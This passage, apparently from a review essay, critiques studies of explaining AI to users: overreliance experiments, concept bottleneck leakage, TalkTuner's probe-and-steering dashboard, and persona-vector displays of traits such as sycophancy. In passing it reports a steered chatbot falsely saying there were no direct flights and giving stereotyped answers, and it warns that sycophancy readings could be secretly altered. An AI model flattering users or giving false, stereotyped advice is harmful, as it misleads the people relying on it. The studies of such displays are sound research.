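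The systems that made people think also seemed more complex to them. Participants who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong suggestions about ingredients, but not significantly more of its right ones. A company that asked users which design they trusted and chose that one could easily end up with the design that misled them most.

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treats overreliance as a choice about effort. People weigh the cost of checking against what they would gain. In a simplified version, suppose an AI is wrong with probability *q*, checking catches a share *d* of its mistakes, and avoiding a mistake is worth *L*. Checking is then worth the effort *c* if

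$$q\,d\,L>c$$

If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking catches 90% of the mistakes, and each mistake costs a dollar, a check is worth 18 cents. Someone would check if the effort felt as bad as losing 10 cents, but not if it felt as bad as losing 30. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easier. A line drawn through a maze does this because tracing the line is faster than solving the maze. Checking a paragraph about why the AI chose that route might take longer than solving the maze.

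Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the pay all affected how often people followed the AI's wrong answers. Explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions. The argument also fits the earlier results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a flat fee, so correcting the model earned them nothing extra. Bansal and colleagues paid for accuracy, but a few highlighted words don't show whether a beer review is positive overall, so people still have to read the review to check the AI's answer.

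The circuit-board figures that Truss and colleagues quoted come from an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which heat maps did improve decisions. Inspectors found 93% of the faulty boards with heat maps and 82% without. The overall figure averages accuracy on faulty and sound boards, so inspectors must also have recognised more of the sound boards with heat maps, nearly 100% compared with about 95% without. A heat map shows an inspector where to look, and the inspector can then see whether a part is missing.

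Chatbots often make their answers hard to check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges from collections of chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked. About 32% of these answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. These figures measure users' behaviour rather than their attitudes, but they don't measure overreliance, because Biswas and Lin didn't know which answers were right. They also couldn't see whether people clicked on links or looked things up elsewhere.

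### Models that have to use named concepts

A concept bottleneck model gives people something more specific to check. It first predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen and named, and then uses only those predictions to reach its answer:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

For a knee X-ray *x*, the concepts $\hat c$ might include bone spurs and a narrow gap between the bones, and the answer $\hat y$ might be a grade for how severe the arthritis is. If a doctor sees that the model has missed a bone spur, they can correct that concept and the model recalculates the grade. With an ordinary model, the doctor could only overrule the final grade.

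Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested such models on knee X-rays and pictures of birds in 2020. Correcting the concepts made the answers more accurate. On the X-rays, correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, the researchers simulated the doctor by copying the right values from the data. Real doctors would sometimes miss an error or change a concept that was already right, so they could end up relying too much on the model's concepts instead of its answer.

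There is also a problem with the concepts themselves. Training usually rewards the model both for the right concepts and for the right answer:

$$\text{loss}=\text{error}(\hat y,\,y)+\lambda\sum_j\text{error}(\hat c_j,\,c_j)$$

The predicted concepts are usually probabilities rather than yes or no, so they can carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the list of concepts includes bone spurs but not the gap between the bones. The model could learn to give spurs a probability of 0.98 when a knee with spurs has a narrow gap and 0.90 when it doesn't, and to classify any knee above 0.94 as severe. A doctor would take both values to mean that the knee has spurs and conclude that the gap played no part.

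Leakage can also spoil corrections. If the doctor confirms the spurs in the knee with the normal gap, the value goes from 0.90 to 1 and the grade changes to severe, even though the doctor only agreed with the model. Developers can prevent this by training the last step on true yes-or-no values and giving it only yes-or-no values when the model is used. The model then can't use the gap, so its answers may get worse unless someone adds the gap to the list of concepts. A simple test for this kind of leakage is to round every concept's value to 0 or 1 and count how many answers change.

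## Showing a chatbot's internal state to its users

A panel next to the conversation could show a chatbot's users what researchers can read from the model's activations. Before a reply appears, the panel might warn the user that the chatbot is going to flatter them.

Few researchers have tried showing a chatbot's internal state to ordinary users. Huang, Yeh and colleagues' *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) lists 11 interfaces for seeing or changing a network's internal state, and only three are for people without technical training. One shows what a chatbot's activations indicate about the user, and the other two show what the activations indicate about the chatbot's behaviour.

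### A dashboard about the user

Chen, Wu and colleagues built the first of these, TalkTuner, and described it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). It uses linear probes to extract estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class from LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat version of Llama 2, and displays them.

To train the probes, the researchers needed conversations in which they knew the user's details, so they had language models write 13,900 of them, playing users such as an older adult or a man. To read the user's gender, for example, the program adds the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to the end of the conversation and applies the probe to the activation at the last word. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94 to 98% of the time. Asking the chatbot directly would have worked less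 well, because it declined to state the user's gender in 88% of conversations.

Users can also change a reading, for example by setting "male" to 100%. The program then adds a direction to the model's activations, and the model gives a new answer. Chen and colleagues tested this on 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model in opposite directions to get two answers to each question, and GPT-4 was asked to match the answers to the two kinds of user. It was right for 93% of the questions about gender, 97% of those about social class and all of those about age and education, where guessing would be right half the time. These directions came from a second set of probes, trained on the activation at the end of the user's message. The directions that were best for reading an attribute were worse for changing it, with success rates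 of 80 to 93%.

Some changes affected facts as well as style. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

### Accurate about the user or about the model

Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to plan a trip, an exercise routine and an outfit for a party. The researchers compared the readings with what the participants said about their age, gender and education. After six turns of conversation, the readings were right 78% of the time on average.

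This figure is less impressive than it looks. All 19 participants had a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. A panel that always showed an adult woman with a college education would have been right more than 80% of the time in this group. A test on comments by 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known is better evidence that the gender probe works. The probe was right 85% of the time, averaged over men and women, compared with 50% for guessing.

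Averaged over all turns, including early ones that gave little information about the user, the panel's accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. After one woman told the chatbot that she didn't own any dresses, the panel showed her as a man with little schooling. It changed another woman's displayed gender to male after she mentioned that she enjoyed outdoor activities. The group is too small to show that the difference would hold for other users, but the mistakes follow familiar stereotypes.

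A reading can be wrong about the user and still correctly indicate how the chatbot will answer. Chen and colleagues saw this several times with gender. One man, for example, saw that the panel listed him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses. This kind of accuracy, which the 78% figure doesn't measure, is more useful to someone who wants to know why they got a strange answer.

### What participants trusted

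Ten of the 19 participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the panel was right about them. But the panel's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the chatbot's answers are true. The panel might correctly show that a user has a low income while the chatbot wrongly tells them that there are no direct flights to Hawaii.

Trust fell when participants used the controls to look for stereotyped answers, and nearly half of them found some. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he set his social class to low. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings that produced a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".

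Like researchers steering a model, these participants changed one thing and watched the output. This is a better check than looking at the panel alone, but one new answer is weak evidence. A chatbot may word its answer differently each time, and setting a reading to 100% may push the model further than an ordinary conversation would. To show that the chatbot gives women shorter answers, a user would have to repeat the comparison on many questions.

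Chen and colleagues measured participants' opinions through questionnaires and interviews. Participants strongly wanted to see the panel in future (6.1 out of 7), though five found it uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. The researchers didn't record whether anyone accepted a false answer or rejected a true one.

### Predicting a chatbot's personality

Many people now write their own instructions for a chatbot, for example to make it a supportive friend. The model receives these instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation starts. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tried to show people in advance what personality their instructions would produce.

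They used persona vectors, which are differences of means for character traits. For empathy, the small model Llama 3.2 3B answered 40 questions under five versions of an instruction to be compassionate and five versions of an instruction to be detached. A second language model discarded answers that did not express the intended trait. To score a new system prompt, the program measures how far the activation at the prompt's last token lies along the resulting vector.

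The screen showed 16 traits, in eight opposite pairs, as wedges around a circle. A longer wedge meant a higher score. Desirable traits were in a green sector, harmful ones in red and neutral ones in grey.

To check the scores, the researchers had another language model write system prompts that called for each trait at five levels, from weak to strong. The level explained 73 to 90% of the variation in the scores for five of the eight pairs, including empathy and toxicity. It explained just over half for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and only 34% for hallucination (making things up).

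All the wedges looked equally reliable. Pointing at one showed a definition and a percentage, but no warning that the reading for hallucination was much weaker than the one for empathy. A user worried about false answers would have been relying on the worst reading on the screen. The researchers tested even the strong scores only in a limited way, comparing them with the trait level that a prompt requested rather than with how the chatbot then behaved.

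### What users misjudged

Eighty people each wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. Before seeing its persona scores, they predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each trait. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. On average, people expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, honest and funny than its scores indicated, and less sycophantic and serious.

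Karny and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably anticipate a chatbot's behaviour, but their comparison of predictions with persona scores depends on how they matched the two scales. Suppose someone expects a chatbot to be fairly empathetic and chooses 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers treat 5 as the midpoint and convert this to 0.6. A persona score of 1 is the highest they got from prompts designed to be as empathetic as possible. If this person's prompt scores 0.4, the researchers count the prediction as too high, although the person had no way of knowing what a score of 1 looked like.

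People could tell which prompts were more empathetic than others. Their predictions for empathy correlated with the scores at 0.68, and the correlations were significant for all 15 traits. The 11 errors came from only eight ratings, so expecting too much honesty and expecting too little sycophancy are largely the same mistake. The researchers acknowledge that converting the ratings may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

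About half the participants then saw the circle of traits, and everyone chatted with their chatbot for ten minutes. They could change the prompt at any time. Participants wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts with the display and 1.58 without it. The final chatbots had similar scores in both groups, so the display seems to have had little effect on what people built. This may be partly because all the participants were trying to make a supportive companion and most were satisfied with their first attempt.

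After the chat, people with the display rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues attribute this difference to the display, but the group with the display had also reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the increase in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437). The evidence that the display raised trust is therefore weak. If it did raise trust, that would be worrying, because the same people were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

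One participant used the display as its designers hoped. The participant had asked for truth and honesty, noticed that the display showed little weight on these traits, and then caught the chatbot giving false information. But nobody counted how often the display also showed little weight on these traits for chatbots that told the truth.

### A display that updates at every turn

A chatbot's behaviour can change during a conversation, and a display based only on the system prompt can't show this. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, therefore recalculated the scores after each message. They used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and six pairs of traits. Each score is

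$$s=\frac{a\cdot v}{|v|^2}$$

where *v* is the direction for the trait and *a* is the activation at the last token of the user's message, just before the chatbot answers. The program then rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1. Besides the circle of traits, the screen had a chart of how one trait had changed over the conversation, and it highlighted whichever trait had moved most since the last message.

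In the experiment, 246 people each had two ten-minute conversations. Nobody saw a display in the first. In the second, 81 people had no display, 85 had a static one based on the system prompt, and 80 had the updated one. Everyone rated the six traits before and after chatting. The researchers measured how far these ratings were from the activation scores:

$$\text{error}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(r_t-s_t)^2}$$

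Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the person's rating of a trait, converted to the same scale, and *s<sub>t</sub>* is its score. The table gives the difference in error between groups in standard deviations, where a negative number means a smaller error:

| When people rated | Scores used for comparison | Either display against none | Updated display against static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatting | from the system prompt | −0.49 | not reported |
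| After chatting | from the system prompt | −0.34 | not significant |
| After chatting | from the last turn | −0.35 | not significant |
| After chatting | average over all turns | −0.36 | −0.32 |

The researchers had chosen the last row as their main result because they asked people to judge the whole conversation. A difference of 0.36 standard deviations means that about 64% of people with a display would have a smaller error than the average person without one. The two figures in that row imply that most of the benefit came from the updated display, and that the static display reduced the error by only about 0.2 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

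By the end, people without a display rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale than at the start, while those with a display showed no increase. Karny and colleagues suggest that the displays kept overconfidence in check. This is plausible, but a significant rise in one group and none in the others does not by itself show that the groups differed.

### Whether the display gave away the answers

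Karny and colleagues compared people's ratings with the same activation scores that the displays showed. Before the chat, the rating form was next to the circle of traits, so people could copy the correct answers from the screen. The researchers treat these pre-chat ratings mainly as a check that people could read the display.

They argue that the later ratings are different because people had to judge the whole conversation and no single turn showed the average. But the form appeared within the chat screen, and the updated display had shown the score for every turn, so people could estimate the average from the chart by eye. Where a trait's score stayed fairly steady, even copying the most recent value would bring them close to the average.

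One participant in the role-play condition, for example, asked for advice on making friends and finding work as an audiobook narrator, ignored the display, and described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic". The chatbot's empathy score had been negative at every turn, averaging −0.38, so Karny and colleagues counted the participant's top rating of 1 as an error of 1.38. Copying the score from the sixth turn, −0.64, would have reduced the error to 0.26. Yet they themselves write that the chatbot's replies read as supportive.

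Scoring people against the same activation score that the display shows them is circular. Suppose independent readers would rate a chatbot's empathy at 0.8, but its activation score is −0.4. Someone who agrees with the readers without seeing the display has an error of 1.2. Someone who sees the display and compromises at 0.2 has an error of 0.6. The researchers would conclude that the display had halved this person's error, although it had moved their rating away from the readers' rating. A display of random numbers would also appear to help if the researchers scored people against those numbers.

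The researchers checked the scores against system prompts that called for each trait at one of ten levels, and the level explained at least 90% of the variation in scores for all six traits. Three people also rated a sample of those prompts and were off by only about one level on average. In simulated conversations, messages written to bring out a trait moved its score in the expected direction, but the size of the change varied a lot. With the ordinary assistant, messages meant to make it empathetic raised its empathy score by 0.66, while messages meant to make it sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06, a change that a user would hardly have seen on the display.

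The empathy score may also measure something besides empathy. The researchers found its direction by contrasting compassionate answers with detached, factual ones, so a question that calls for a factual answer could lower the score even if the chatbot is kind. When one participant asked whether it was always a good idea to put the maximum into a retirement account, the score fell to −0.65 and stayed low for the next nine turns. The participant didn't see these scores, because they had the static display, which still indicated mild empathy. They nevertheless reached the same conclusion, judging the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring".

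Chatting without a display made people's ratings less accurate by the study's measure. In the first session, their average error rose from 0.57 before the conversation to 0.63 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. Karny and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a chatbot's text conceals its internal state. The result could equally mean that the scores don't measure what people mean by words like "empathetic". Asking people who hadn't seen the scores to rate the transcripts would help decide between these explanations.

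### Letting people run the experiments

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) instead gave non-experts some of the tools that researchers use. Their program displays a grid with a row for each token of a prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the word that the logit lens reads from the activation there. Users can drag a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's to copy the activation across. For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with Rome. After a user copies in one activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model completes the sentence with Paris.

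The idea grew out of a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a programming notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One typed a series of analogies, "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:", and found that "steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, though the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This looked like a gender stereotype that the final answer did not show, but the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model in general.

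That reaction was sensible because the word might have come from the other words in the prompt, or from the way the logit lens translates middle layers, and a single example can't rule out either. The student would have needed to try many occupations and swap the order of men and women, as researchers had to do with word-vector analogies. Another student produced many versions of a prompt but had too many graphs to read.

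The main experiment compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a small language model works. Sixty-one people without a background in AI used one of the two and then answered 13 multiple-choice questions. The PatchLens group got 7.44 right on average, and the Transformer Explainer group got 8.66. The diagram may have taught people more, but the result is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. It is also unclear how much either group learned, since participants weren't tested beforehand.

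The PatchLens group nevertheless rated their own understanding slightly higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. They did worst on three topics, including the difference between a model being confident and being correct, and between producing an answer and looking it up. These are probably the most useful topics for someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot. People also overrated themselves most on these topics, though this comparison again requires converting a rating into a percentage.

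PatchLens did get people to experiment. Twenty-one of its 32 users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 people using the diagram. Those 21 mostly put their own content into question forms from the tutorial, such as asking the model for something they had "told" it earlier. PatchLens users also reported less mental effort than diagram users (a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 8).

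Understanding the mechanism may not be enough to improve decisions. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails did not stop people from following its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of the right ones. But Clerc and colleagues found that a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's answers.

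### How a user could notice a wrong reading

The four studies differ most in what they counted as correct and in how a user could discover that the screen was wrong:

| Study | Standard of correctness | What people did | How they could catch a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Participants' own age, gender and education | Asked for advice, changed the readings, gave opinions | Compare it with what they know about themselves, or change it and read the new answer |
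| Karny and colleagues, 2025 | Persona scores | Predicted traits, wrote prompts, rated trust | Compare it with the chatbot's replies |
| Karny and colleagues, 2026 | The activation scores used in the display | Rated traits before and after chatting | Compare it with the replies, but the study counted disagreement as the user's error |
| Lincroft and colleagues | Facts about how language models work | Ran experiments, took a test | Repeat the experiment with other prompts |

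Users can easily check a reading of their own gender, but they already know their gender. A reading of sycophancy would be more useful because flattery is hard to notice, but that also makes the reading hard to check. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could secretly lower the displayed level of sycophancy to make its product look more honest.

PatchLens lets people repeat an experiment, but they may not know what a failed one means. If copying an activation changes nothing, the information may be stored elsewhere, the prompts may be badly chosen, or the program may be broken. A researcher would learn something from this result, but one participant who spent a long time dragging cells concluded only that it hadn't worked. In an earlier trial, two people rightly lost confidence in the program after a bug caused misleading results for prompts that ended in a space.

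The words on a display can also mislead. Huang and colleagues warn that describing what a model "believes" or "wants" invites people to see intentions in statistical patterns. It is still unclear whether more technical wording would prevent this. Six TalkTuner users compared the chatbot's model of them to the way people form impressions of each other, and one found the resemblance "very reassuring".

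None of the four experiments measured reliance. Two smaller studies also had other aims. *DimSteer* (2026) compared sliders with written instructions as ways to steer a text's style, and asked 16 people about effort and control. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asked 18 ChatGPT users how they felt about personal details that a model could infer from their past chats.

A simple experiment could test whether sycophancy readings help people judge when to rely on a chatbot. People would ask it for advice on questions with known answers, some of which it gets wrong because it agrees with a mistake in the question. One group would see no display, another would see the real readings, and a third would see readings from someone else's conversation. If the real readings were useful, the second group would reject more of the wrong answers than the other two without rejecting more of the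 right ones. If the second and third groups did equally well, any benefit would have come from having a warning on the screen rather than from information about the model's internal state.
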